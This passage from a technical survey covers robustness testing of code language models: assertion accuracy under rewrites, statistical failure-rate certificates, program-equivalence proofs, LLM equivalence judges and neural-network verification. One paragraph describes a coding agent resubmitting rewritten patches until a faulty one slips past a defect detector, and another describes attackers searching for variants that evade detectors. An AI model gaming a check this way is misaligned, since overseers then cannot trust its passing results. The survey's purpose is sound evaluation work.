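Stable averages can hide changed answers, as with o3-mini's unchanged F1 score. A more striking example comes from Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*. SystemVerilog is a language for describing and checking digital circuits, and an assertion is a condition that the circuit must satisfy. Consider this fragment:

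```
if (a)      x = y;
else if (b) x = z;
```

The second assignment runs only when `a` is false and `b` is true, so its assertion needs the condition `!a && b`. A model that writes only `b` has not accounted for the earlier branch.

Aditi gave two small open models 40 circuit descriptions containing 295 such assignments, then the same descriptions after one of three rewrites. The rewrites reversed the operands of "and" or "or", replaced names with neutral ones such as `id_000`, or added redundant parentheses. A scoring program compared each generated condition with the correct one on every combination of truth values, so it accepted any logically equivalent wording. The models ran without random sampling, so ordinary run-to-run variation could not have caused a changed answer.

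| Model | Rewrite | Accuracy before and after | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Operand order | 70.0% → 67.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Renaming | 69.8% → 68.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Parentheses | 69.8% → 58.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Operand order | 53.2% → 58.2% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Renaming | 53.9% → 63.7% | 19.5% |
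| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Parentheses | 53.9% → 49.8% | 27.0% |

If a model gets B answers right before the rewrite, loses L of them and gains G new ones, it gets B − L + G right afterwards. For DeepSeek under renaming, that is 159 − 31 + 60 = 188. DeepSeek lost nearly a fifth of its originally correct answers even though its total rose, so a tester who looked only at the totals would miss those losses and conclude that renaming helped. Qwen's accuracy barely changed under renaming because its 21 losses and 18 gains almost cancelled out.

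With only 40 programs, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's 19.5% runs from 8.8% to 30.6%, and only one of the six changes in accuracy (Qwen's fall under parentheses) is clearly different from zero. The rise from 53.9% to 63.7% may therefore be due to chance. Each of the 31 lost answers is still a counterexample to invariance, however imprecise the rates are. Aditi inspected 30 losses by hand across the two models and found them all genuine, although two broke only the required output format. Both models are small and ran in a compressed form on a laptop-class chip, so the rates can't be generalized to frontier models.

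### Stability without sensitivity

A model may also give stable answers because they depend little on what the code does. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, measured both robustness and sensitivity. They asked four models, including GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, to write solutions to 164 programming problems, then edited each solution in eight ways. Four edits kept its behaviour, and four were meant to change it, for example by negating a condition or deleting a definition. The models had to summarise the code, name it and predict its output.

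After an edit to the code, the new summary was about 0.9 similar to the old one on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the edit changed the code's behaviour. In one case, negated conditions turned a test for prime numbers into a function that returned false for every number from 2 upwards, and Code Llama summarised both versions in much the same way. A robustness test alone would have given these models a good mark, even though their summaries hardly depended on whether the edit changed behaviour.

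The models distinguished the two kinds of edit a little better when they predicted outputs. They kept the same prediction for 64% of the equivalent programs and 53% of the changed ones. Even a perfect model would keep some predictions for the changed programs, because an edit can alter a program's behaviour on some inputs but not on the tested one. The similarity score for summaries is also rough, since it may rate two texts on the same subject as close even when one of them is wrong. These defects affect the exact numbers, but they don't account for the prime-number example.

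Nguyen and colleagues found little difference on either measure among versions of DeepSeek-Coder ranging from 1.3 to 33 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, but output prediction, at least, is still fragile, as GPT-5.2's large drop after renaming shows.

### What 299 clean runs certify

Random sampling can't certify invariance over a huge set, but it can certify a limit on how often the model fails. Fix a program P and a distribution D over its variants, and let p be the failure rate:

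p = Pr[M(P′) ≠ M(P)], for P′ drawn from D.

If the failure probability p were 1% or more, 299 independent draws would all pass with probability at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. After 299 passes and no failures, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. This is the smallest number of passes that works, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 0.05.

This calculation does not depend on the size of S(P), so the same 299 runs are enough for a thousand variants or for 10¹⁸. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs give an upper limit of about 3/n. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 runs, and one in a million takes about three million.

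The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. If many testers used it on models that fail at least 1% of the time, at most 5% of them would see no failures and wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%.

Real tests often produce a few failures, and the Clopper–Pearson method of 1934 covers those cases. For k failures in n draws, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α.

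The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. Any larger p would make a result this good less likely than α, so the method rules it out. With α = 0.05, one failure in 299 draws gives an upper limit of about 1.6%, and a tester who expects one failure needs 473 draws to keep the limit below 1%. A two-sided interval, which also gives a lower limit, allows an error of 0.025 at each end. Its upper limit is 1.23% after 299 clean runs, and bringing that below 1% takes 368 clean runs. The method doesn't use the usual bell-curve approximation, which would give an absurd interval from 0% to 0% after a clean batch.

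The calculation is valid only if the tester fixes the number of draws in advance. Someone who discards every batch with a failure and starts again will eventually get a clean batch. At a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one clean batch passes 50% by the fourteenth attempt. The calculation is also invalid if developers retrain the model on the failures and then reuse the old sample.

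The draws also have to be independent. Suppose a tester picks 10 programs at random, tries 30 variants of each, and all 300 pass. Variants of one program tend to pass or fail together, so these passes are not equivalent to 300 independent draws from a wider population of programs. Counting each program once, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of programs would show a failure in such a test. Aditi allowed for this dependence by resampling whole programs, which is why the intervals in that study are so wide. The small number of runs per task in the agent study has a similar effect. Even an agent that solved all 20 variants of an issue could have a failure rate of nearly 14% on that issue.

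### Lumos: a language for writing such tests

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a small programming language for certificates of this kind. The user writes a program that draws one random prompt, sends it to the model and records whether the answer was acceptable. Lumos runs that program n times and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval or a similar bound. To draw a prompt, the program usually samples nodes from a graph, where each node contains a piece of text such as a question or a medical term, and puts their text into a template.

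The published examples deal with subjects such as driving, privacy and medical questions. A specification for `get_byte` would follow the same pattern, shown here in plain pseudocode:

```
estimate from 299 draws, 95% confidence:
    names = three distinct names, drawn uniformly from the list
    P2    = rename(P, names)
    record M(P2) == M(P)
```

Lumos starts every draw from the same state, and it requires that external tools keep no memory between draws and don't change during the test. An interface that reuses earlier answers would break the no-memory requirement. The certificate also depends on the program that judges the answers. Comparing two labels is simple, but a certificate about generated explanations is only as reliable as the program's judgment of whether two explanations agree.

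One of the driving examples shows how closely a certificate is tied to its distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, whether a right turn was possible in simulated road scenes where the correct answer was always yes. Using 200 scenes at noon in clear weather, they certified that the model answers correctly between 78% and 88% of the time. Using 200 scenes in heavy rain, they certified an interval of 3% to 10%. Both certificates are valid, but a buyer who saw only the first would not learn that the model is usually wrong in heavy rain.

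For LLMs, the certificate must also specify how the model generates its answers. In the privacy example, Chaudhary and colleagues drew one answer per prompt from Qwen-3 4B and put the probability that it kept an email address private at 94% to 99%. They then used a separate verifier to bound that probability over everything the model could generate, including answers its default settings tend not to produce. Averaged over ten specifications, the bounds were 52% and 76%. A certificate obtained under one setting may therefore not apply to a product that uses another.

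Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantee available for deployed language models. They reason that the input space is so vast that some failures are inevitable, and that methods that analyse the network itself don't scale and need weights that vendors keep secret. This argument is reasonable for large commercial models but weaker for a small defect classifier whose owner has the weights and cares about one narrow set of variants.

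### Sampled variants and chosen variants

The certificate limits the failure rate only for variants drawn from D, but an attacker chooses which variants to submit. If just one of the 10¹⁸ variants makes a detector miss a planted bug, an attacker who finds it can submit it every time. The detector then fails on all of the attacker's submissions, even though the certificate is still true.

Even when a model passes the test, a bad variant may not be hard to find. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has about a 22% chance of passing a 299-run test. An attacker who can query that model and tries random variants will need 200 attempts on average to find a failure. To keep the chance of success below 1% against an attacker with 10,000 random attempts, the failure rate would have to be about one in a million, which takes three million clean runs to certify. These figures assume that the attacker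 chooses variants at random. In the code2seq experiment, choosing parameter names by gradient did about 15 times as much damage as choosing them at random.

An average-case guarantee is enough for many uses, because most code comes from programmers who rename variables for clarity, not from attackers. If a model explains unfamiliar code to a new employee, a certified failure rate below 1% on realistic renamings is useful, and requiring protection against the worst of 10¹⁸ names would be excessive. An average-case guarantee is not enough for a malware classifier, whose inputs come from people trying to evade it.

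Even without an attacker, the test distribution has to resemble real use. Let D′ be the distribution of variants in deployment, and suppose that no variant is more than c times as likely under D′ as under D. Then

failure rate under D′ ≤ c × failure rate under D.

If c is 3, a limit of 1% becomes a limit of 3%, which may be acceptable. But if the tester draws uniformly from the 10¹² possible renamings of `get_byte`, while programmers use a thousand sensible ones equally often, c is about a billion and the certificate guarantees nothing about the programmers' code. Drawing the names from real renamings in a project's history would match programmers' choices far better, though the next team may choose names differently.

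Feedback can also lead users to search for inputs that fool a detector, even when they don't intend to. Suppose a coding agent has to get its patch past a defect detector and rewrites the patch each time it is flagged, until a version passes. This is much like a query-based attack. If a faulty patch has an independent 1% chance of passing on each attempt, it has about a 40% chance of passing within 50 attempts. A tester can still get a valid limit on the failure rate in this situation by sampling whole editing sessions and counting a session as a failure if a faulty patch passes at any point.

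## Proving that the test variants are equivalent programs

A robustness test assumes that every variant behaves like the original, and published tools often break that assumption. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 transformations from 28 papers, all of them meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. They applied 39 of these to C and C++ functions, inspected the results by hand, and judged that 23 changed what a function did.

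The 59% is the share of transformations that Hort and colleagues rejected, not the share of variants in published tests that are wrong. They checked up to 20 rewritten functions per transformation and rejected the transformation if they found an error, so a tool that fails on one rare construct counts the same as a tool that always fails. Some errors arose because their dataset contained constructs that the tools' developers seem not to have considered. The 16 transformations that passed may also produce errors. A transformation that is right on 20 randomly chosen functions could still, at 95% confidence, be wrong on nearly 14% of all functions.

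### How a harmless rewrite goes wrong

One tool renamed a C variable but missed its uses in inline assembly, which is machine-level code embedded in the C source. Another moved the definition of a loop variable into the loop, roughly like this:

```c
/* before */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) load(i);
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) store(i);

/* after */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) load(i);
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) store(i);    /* i no longer exists here */
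```

The compiler normally rejects the second version, so a tester can discard it. But if the file contains a global variable `i`, the code compiles and overwrites that variable.

Python makes silent errors easier still. Replacing `a + b` with `b + a` is harmless for integers, but it turns `"ab" + "cd"` from `"abcd"` into `"cdab"`. Python decides only at run time whether `+` adds numbers or joins strings, so a tool that looks only at the text often can't tell which case it has. Renaming can go wrong through capture, where the new name already means something else:

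```python
rate = 0.2

def tax(price): return price * rate    # tax(100) is 20
def tax(rate):  return rate * rate     # tax(100) is 10000
```

Language models make the same kinds of mistake when they write the transformations. In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3 derive 163 transformations from the Rust language's reference manual. They ran programs before and after each rewrite and removed duplicates, which left 31. Of the 28 failures they explain, 12 misused closures (small functions that can use the variables around them), 9 were not valid Rust, 4 changed the scope or meaning of a name, and 3 had other causes. The study tests conventional code analysers, but a robustness test of a code model needs the same kind of variants.

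### Test suites and random inputs

The usual safeguard is to run the same tests before and after the rewrite. For deterministic programs, a test with two different results proves that the programs differ, but matching results prove only that they agree on the tested inputs. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, label program pairs for a benchmark called CETBench this way. They keep a behaviour-breaking edit only if it makes at least one test fail, and a harmless edit only if every test passes. A failing test therefore proves each "inequivalent" label that comes from a behaviour-breaking edit, while the "equivalent" labels are only likely to be right.

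The gap matters more when a search picks the variants. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) call a transformation semantics-preserving if an equivalence oracle accepts its output for every program, but their oracle only runs unit tests. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent and code 20 new Python transformations, which a search then chained together. Each round applied every transformation to the current candidates, discarded the results that failed a test, and kept the five that a clone detector rated most different from the original. After ten rounds, the variants' average distance from their originals was 0.947, as measured by a fine-tuned CodeBERT, where 0 means a clone and 1 means unrelated code. Four older, hand-written transformations reached only 0.243.

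Broken variants could fully explain that result only if nearly all the variants were broken, so the weakness is probably real. But the search selects for programs that look different and pass the tests, and these can include programs that misbehave on untested inputs. A check that is adequate for random variants may therefore be too weak for optimised ones.

Random differential testing replaces the fixed suite with generated inputs and compares the two programs' outputs. The original program supplies the expected results, so nobody has to write them down. The guarantee has the same form as the statistical certificates for models. After 2,995 agreeing runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the programs differ on less than 0.1% of inputs drawn the same way. This is of little use for the faulty and patched versions of `get_byte`, because they differ only when `idx` equals `len`, and two independent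 random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion draws. Good test generators therefore favour boundary values, which helps with this bug but not with all bugs.

### Asking a solver for a differing input

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula, for example about 32-bit numbers, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To check whether two programs are equivalent, a tool turns both into formulas over the same unknown input and uses the solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ.

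Suppose a rewriting tool replaces `x` with `x * 2 / 2`, where `x` is a signed 32-bit integer and results that are too large wrap around, as they do in Java. The question for the solver is:

```
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (not (= x (bvsdiv (bvmul x #x00000002) #x00000002))))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

Here `bvmul` multiplies and `bvsdiv` divides signed 32-bit values. The solver returns `sat`, meaning that the variants differ on some input, and provides such an input. One example is x = 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824). Doubling it gives 2³¹, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer, so the result wraps around to −2³¹. Halving that gives −2³⁰, the original number with the wrong sign.

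The solver can translate the question into one about 32 separate bits instead of trying all 4.3 billion inputs. Doubling moves every bit one place to the left and drops the top one. Halving moves them back and fills the top place with a copy of the sign bit. Together, these steps replace the top bit of x with a copy of the bit below it, so the programs differ exactly when those two bits differ, which happens for half of all inputs. Random testing would find the error almost at once, but a hand-written suite that uses only small numbers would miss it.

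With the added assumption that −2³⁰ ≤ x < 2³⁰, the solver returns `unsat`, which proves that the two expressions agree on all of the roughly two billion remaining inputs. The same method easily handles `get_byte`. If we search for a case where `idx > len` and `idx >= len` have different truth values, the solver returns one where `idx` equals `len`.

The answer depends on the language rules in the encoding, as the same small expression shows.

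| Where the code runs | Is `x * 2 / 2` the same as `x`? |
|---|---|
| Java `int` | No: 2³⁰ becomes −2³⁰ |
| C `uint32_t` | No: 2³¹ becomes 0 |
| C `int` (32 bits) | Only when the doubling doesn't overflow, because C leaves signed overflow undefined |
| Python `int`, with `//` for division | Yes, because integers have no size limit |
| Python `int`, with `/` for division | No: 3 becomes 3.0 |

A solver checks only the formula it receives. If the tool that produces the formula treats Java integers as unlimited in size, the solver can give a valid proof of a claim that is false for the Java program.

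The simplest way to handle loops is to copy the loop body a fixed number of times and ignore longer runs. With a bound of ten, the solver checks every input that needs at most ten iterations, including combinations a tester would be unlikely to try, but the variants could still differ on inputs that need more.

### Checking one pair after the rewrite

Translation validation applies this kind of check to the input and output of a single run of a compiler or rewriting tool. It treats the tool as a black box, so the tool can be unverified, closed-source or a language model. Alive2 does this for LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. It translates the code from before and after an optimisation into solver formulas, unrolling loops up to a bound.

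Alive2 checks refinement, which means that the new code may do only what the old code was allowed to do. Refinement can hold in one direction but not the other. In C, a compiler may replace `x * 2 / 2` with `x`, because the result is right whenever the old code had defined behaviour. The reverse is wrong because it introduces undefined behaviour on large inputs that used to be safe.

A tester who accepts refinement in only one direction may accept variants whose correct label differs from the original's. As an earlier section described, a compiler may turn the faulty `get_byte` into the patched one, and that change would pass a refinement check. A test generator for vulnerability detectors therefore needs to check both directions. In this example, the check from the patched version to the faulty one would fail.

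Compiling P and P′ is often the easiest way to prove that renaming preserved the program's behavior. The two normally compile to identical machine code if the compiler leaves out debugging information, and identical binaries behave identically. The proof holds for that compiler and those settings.

This method also applies to machine code. *Verification of Functional Correctness of Code Diversification Techniques* (Jang, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2021) checks the output of three diversifiers, security tools that rearrange a program's machine code so that an attack on one copy doesn't work on the next. Diversifiers insert instructions that do nothing, reorder functions and move local variables to other places in memory. A robustness test of a binary code model would make much the same changes.

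The checker splits both versions of a function into blocks of instructions without jumps. It expresses each block's effect on registers and memory as a formula, so an inserted instruction that copies a register to itself disappears. Then it compares the two versions block by block from the start. Each pair of blocks must have matching effects and corresponding branches, although the checker may skip an added block that does nothing. As it goes, it records which memory slot in the new version holds which old variable. If it finishes without finding a mismatch, the two versions are equivalent in a strong sense that also covers whether they run forever.

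Jang and colleagues ran this on the 93 programs of GNU Coreutils, the standard Unix command-line tools, under nine combinations of diversifier and compiler setting. They report 85,315 proofs, counting the same function separately under each setting. The checker could not handle another 7,454 cases. It found no errors in the diversifiers' output and caught every bug the researchers inserted by hand. The share of functions with a proof ranged from 87.7% to 95.95% across the settings and tended to fall as the compiler optimised more aggressively.

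### Loops without a bound

A relational proof avoids unrolling loops by showing that the states of two programs stay related from one iteration to the next. The following functions both add up 4 × 0, 4 × 1, 4 × 2 and so on, but the second replaces the multiplication with a running total `k`.

```c
unsigned f(unsigned n) {
    unsigned i = 0, s = 0;
    while (i < n) { s += 4 * i; i++; }
    return s;
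}

unsigned g(unsigned n) {
    unsigned j = 0, t = 0, k = 0;
    while (j < n) { t += k; k += 4; j++; }
    return t;
}
```

A product program combines the two into one, so that an ordinary verification tool can reason about both at once:

```c
void product(unsigned n) {
    unsigned i = 0, s = 0, j = 0, t = 0, k = 0;
    while (i < n) {          /* i == j, s == t, k == 4 * i */
        s += 4 * i;  i++;
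        t += k;  k += 4;  j++;
    }
    assert(s == t);
}
```

The comment in the loop is a relational invariant, a statement about the variables of both programs that is true before every iteration. A proof needs three short checks:

1. It holds at the start, when all five variables are 0.
2. One iteration preserves it. Since k = 4i, both sums grow by the same amount, and afterwards k + 4 = 4(i + 1).
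3. It gives the desired result. Because i = j, both loops stop after the same iteration, and at that point s = t.

None of the checks depends on how many times the loop runs, so the proof covers every n. An SMT solver can do each of the three checks in one step, and wrap-around doesn't invalidate the proof because both programs wrap in the same way.

The difficult part is finding the invariant, which was easy here because the loops match one for one. Insertion sort and merge sort have no such correspondence, so a proof that they agree has to show separately that each one sorts. The machine-code checker has a similar restriction. It requires the two versions to branch alike, so it can confirm equivalence when a tool has shuffled a function but not when somebody has rewritten it with a different algorithm.

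### One pair or one rule

Each proof so far covers one original and one variant, whereas a proof for a transformation rule covers every program to which the rule applies. Take the rule that replaces `if (c) A else B` with `if (!c) B else A`. From any starting state, both versions evaluate `c` once. If it is true, both run A, and if it is false, both run B. This argument does not depend on what `c`, A and B contain, so it holds for every choice of them.

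Other rules need a side condition. Nine of the 28 papers that Hort and colleagues collected turn `for` loops into `while` loops, which means moving the increment to the end of the loop body:

```c
/* before */
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
}

/* after */
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;    /* skips i++ */
    sum += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

At the first negative number, the new version skips `i++` and loops forever. Tests without negative numbers would not reveal this. An attempt to prove the rule fails at this step unless the rule also requires that the loop body contain no `continue` belonging to that loop.

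A proof of the rule doesn't cover the program that applies it. Consistent renaming is a correct rule, but the tool that overlooked inline assembly failed to carry it out. Closing this gap requires verifying the tool as well. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, shows that verification on this scale is possible, but it takes a great deal of work. Jang and colleagues considered a verified diversifier out of reach because diversifiers typically build on the gcc or Clang compilers, which would have to be verified first.

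Whether to prove the rewrite rules or check individual pairs of programs depends on how the generator produces its variants. If it applies a short list of simple rewrites millions of times, it makes sense to prove each rule once. Hort and colleagues call for a shared library of transformations with such proofs. If a language model invents a new transformation for every test, checking individual pairs is more practical, and the generator can discard any variant the checker can't prove equivalent. This loses some valid variants, but all the remaining ones are valid if the checker is sound for the relation the task needs.

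Discarding unproved variants also changes what the test covers. If the checker can't handle arrays on the stack, testers would discard every variant that rearranges them, and the test wouldn't reveal a model's weakness on such code. Testers should therefore report which kinds of variant they discarded.

Certifying a whole perturbation set requires a proof that the rule preserves semantics, or at least a proof that covers every choice of parameters for a given program. There are about 10¹² renamings of `get_byte`, too many to prove equivalent one by one, but a single argument about how C resolves names covers them all.

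### What a verified variant adds

Once a tester has proved that P′ ≡ P, a changed answer is a real violation of invariance. Without the proof, the model may have responded correctly to a rewrite that changed the program's behavior. If 50 of a test's 1,000 variants are broken and the model changes its answer on 60 variants, the number of real violations could be anywhere from 10 to 60. Broken variants can also hide a failure of sensitivity. If a rewrite removes a vulnerability and the detector still flags the code, the test counts the unchanged answer as a pass.

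How much broken variants matter depends on the size of the effect. With only the 16 transformations that passed the manual check, the two fine-tuned vulnerability detectors that Hort and colleagues tested still changed their answers in 49% of cases. If as many as 14% of those variants were broken and every broken one changed the answer, at least 35% of all cases would still be real violations. A drop of a few percentage points, like the losses of coding agents on rewritten repositories, leaves much less room for error, so that study's check with over 10,000 tests per project was worthwhile.

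A test can be useful without proofs of equivalence. Zhang and colleagues validated their transformations only by running programs, then inspected the faults they had found. They report no false alarms, compared with six for Statfier, an earlier tool with hand-written rewrites. Developers have confirmed 17 of the 46 faults so far. Having a person inspect every failure can partly replace a proof, but not when a test produces thousands of changed answers that go straight into a score or a training set. Broken variants are especially harmful in a training set because they teach the model to ignore real changes in behaviour.

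However, proving that the variants are equivalent doesn't make a passed test more complete. The proof is about the programs, so it doesn't show how the model would answer on untested variants.

### How far the proofs reach

Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so every checker gives up or runs out of time on some programs. Certain features of ordinary code cause most of these failures.

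| Feature | Why it is difficult | What checkers usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 20 independent `if` statements give about a million paths | Combine paths into one formula |
| Loops | The number of iterations may have no limit | Unroll up to a bound, or look for an invariant |
| Heap memory | Two pointers may or may not refer to the same place | Encode both possibilities, or assume that they don't overlap |
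| Library calls | The source may be missing or huge | Assume only that equal arguments give equal results |
| Concurrency | Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways | Restrict the schedules, or leave threads out |
| Undefined behaviour | The language allows any result | Prove refinement in one direction |

Several of these shortcuts introduce errors. The assumption that a library call returns the same result whenever it gets the same arguments is wrong for a function that reads the clock. It can also be too weak, because a checker with no other information about `abs` can't prove that `abs(x) * abs(x)` equals `x * x`.

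The Coreutils study gives an idea of what is feasible at scale. Its largest program had 133,065 lines of assembly code, but the checker treated each function separately and the rewrites left the code's structure mostly intact. The checker could not follow jumps to addresses computed at run time or reason about local arrays that the diversifier had moved. Jang and colleagues expect obfuscated code to be harder to check, which would make verified variants of malware harder to produce.

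Proofs of deeper rewrites cover much shorter code. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) takes its assembly pairs from a superoptimiser, a program that searches for the fastest instruction sequence equivalent to a given one. In one pair, a loop that counts the 1-bits in a number becomes a single instruction. The superoptimiser first rejects wrong candidates with tests, which take little compute, and then formally verifies the rest. The programs in these pairs are 8 to 29 lines long and average 14.

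Li and colleagues did not have a formal proof that the programs in each of their longer pairs were equivalent. They treated paired graphics-processor programs, which average 437 lines, as equivalent because a compiler produced both from the same computation. This method is reliable only if the compiler has no bugs. For the Python pairs, they relied on a programming contest having accepted both solutions, but a contest may accept a wrong solution if its tests are incomplete.

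For a whole repository, a proof has to proceed function by function. If a rewrite leaves every interface unchanged and each changed function is equivalent to its predecessor, the whole program is equivalent. This reasoning no longer applies when a rewrite renames a public function or moves a file, because other code, configuration files and build scripts may refer to the old name or path as plain text. A checker that analyzes only the source code will miss such references. Repository tests for coding agents use these rewrites, so for now they depend on test suites to check equivalence.

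### Language models as judges of equivalence

A language model can judge whether two variants are equivalent in any common language, needs no encoding and always gives an answer, but that answer can be wrong. Li and colleagues tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 78.0% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied a lot with the kind of rewrite. The best model reached 91.5% on renamed Python programs, but only 68.8% on C programs from which a compiler had removed code, and 62.3% on the graphics programs.

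The overall figures hide a strong bias. On graphics programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, so it mostly answered "different" when the code looked different. It also made the opposite error. Li and colleagues took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and separately deleted each of two instructions that make threads wait for each other. Either deletion lets some threads read or overwrite shared data too early, yet the model still called the programs equivalent both times. It identified the problem when given a hint that such instructions were missing.

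Those models date from January 2025 or earlier. CETBench includes GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and the improvement is uneven. Each pair in the table below starts as two copies of one program or two correct solutions to the same problem, and then receives one to five edits.

| Pair | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, behaviour-breaking edits | 81.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Two copies, harmless edits | 97.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
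| Two solutions, behaviour-breaking edits | 77.4% | 78.4% | 92.6% |
| Two solutions, harmless edits | 71.8% | 70.7% | 54.8% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. GPT-5.1 is best at catching broken programs and worst at accepting sound ones, which suggests it is more inclined to answer "different", not simply better at reading code. Even before the edits, it recognised only 57.1% of the equivalent solutions in the last row. Oza and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found bad reasons behind many correct verdicts. A model would say that two programs differed because they used different algorithms, which was irrelevant, without mentioning the edit that had broken one of them.

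Fine-tuning on such pairs raised the share of breaking edits to identical copies that a small DeepSeek-Coder model caught from 0% to 89.0%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some of the weaker models but lowered GPT-4o's rate on these pairs from 81.0% to 65.5%.

For a test generator, the relevant case is two copies of a program with edits to one or both. If 100 of 1,000 candidate variants were broken, GPT-5.1 at its CETBench rates would accept 7 of the broken variants and about 815 of the 900 sound ones, reducing the share of broken variants from 10% to under 1%. That makes it a useful filter, but it would also reject about 85 sound variants. These would probably tend to be the ones that are hard for language models to judge, which are also the most likely to expose a fault in the model under test.

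Current models may well do better, but a higher success rate still wouldn't make their verdicts proofs. When a sound checker reports that two programs are equivalent, the result follows from the rules of the language, however the variant is written. A language model's verdict lacks that guarantee because it is itself the output of a code model, and it may change when somebody renames a variable.

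A model's answer is more useful when it includes something a tester can check. If the answer is that two programs differ, it can include an input, and running both programs on that input shows whether their outputs differ. If the answer is that they are equivalent, it can include a relational invariant such as k = 4i, and a solver can check the three steps of the proof. A wrong suggestion then wastes some time but can't produce a false proof.

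## Verifying the network over a whole set of variants

An equivalence proof shows that two programs behave the same, but not that the model gives them the same label. Network verification uses the network's weights to try to prove that the label stays the same across a whole region of inputs, without running the network on each one.

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, state the general problem. Given a network N, an input region X and a set ψ of permitted outputs, the verifier has to show that

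N(X) ⊆ ψ.

For a detector that flags `get_byte`, X would contain every renamed version, and ψ would contain every output in which "defective" scores highest. The exact set N(X) is usually too complicated to compute, so most verifiers compute a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the simpler set fits inside ψ, so does N(X), which makes the method sound. If it doesn't fit, either the network changes its answer for some version in X or the approximation was too coarse. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

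### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper bound. For example, a tiny detector might look only at the name of the last parameter of `get_byte`, with three names allowed. The network represents each name by two numbers, its embedding.

| Name | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `idx` | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| `i` | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
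| `pos` | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

It computes the score in two layers and flags the function if the score is above 0.5:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
score = h₂ − 2h₁

The function max(0, z) is a ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in the networks that verifiers handle. IBP works through the network from the input to the score:

1. Draw the smallest box around the three names. Here x₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7.
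2. Bound each weighted sum. For the upper bound, use the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative one. This puts x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 between −0.4 and 0.1, and x₁ + x₂ between 0.6 and 1.1.
3. Apply the ReLU to both ends, which is valid because the function never decreases. Now h₁ lies between 0 and 0.1, and h₂ between 0.6 and 1.1.
4. Bound the score in the same way. It lies between 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and 1.1.

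The lower bound is below 0.5, so IBP gives no certificate, even though the detector flags all three names. IBP loses precision in two places. The box contains points such as (0.1, 0.5) that aren't the embedding of any name, and step 4 combines the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁, although no single input produces both.

Larger networks need rules for more operations. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added rules for two operations that attention layers and recurrent networks require. The first is multiplying two numbers that are each known only to lie within a range. The rule multiplies the ends of the ranges in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. The second is softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. A weight is largest when its own score is at the upper end of its range and all the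 others are at the lower end of theirs.

### Linear bounds and complete solvers

Tighter methods remember how the numbers depend on each other. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods, bound each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons. In the example, the input z to the first ReLU lies between −0.4 and 0.1. On that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, so h₁ ≤ 0.2z + 0.08. Substituting this into the score gives

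score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 2(0.2(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) + 0.08) = 0.6x₁ + 1.4x₂ − 0.24.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.52 on the box, which is enough for a certificate. Zonotopes, another common choice, represent each number as a sum of shared noise terms, so uncertainty from the same source can cancel when numbers are combined. Like IBP, linear bounds and zonotopes are sound but incomplete.

Complete solvers split the problem into cases. If z is negative, then h₁ = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. If z is positive, then h₁ = z and the score is 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.4, which is at least 0.7. The true minimum over the box is therefore 0.6.

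| Method | Proven minimum score | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Case splitting | 0.60 | Yes | Yes, for the box |
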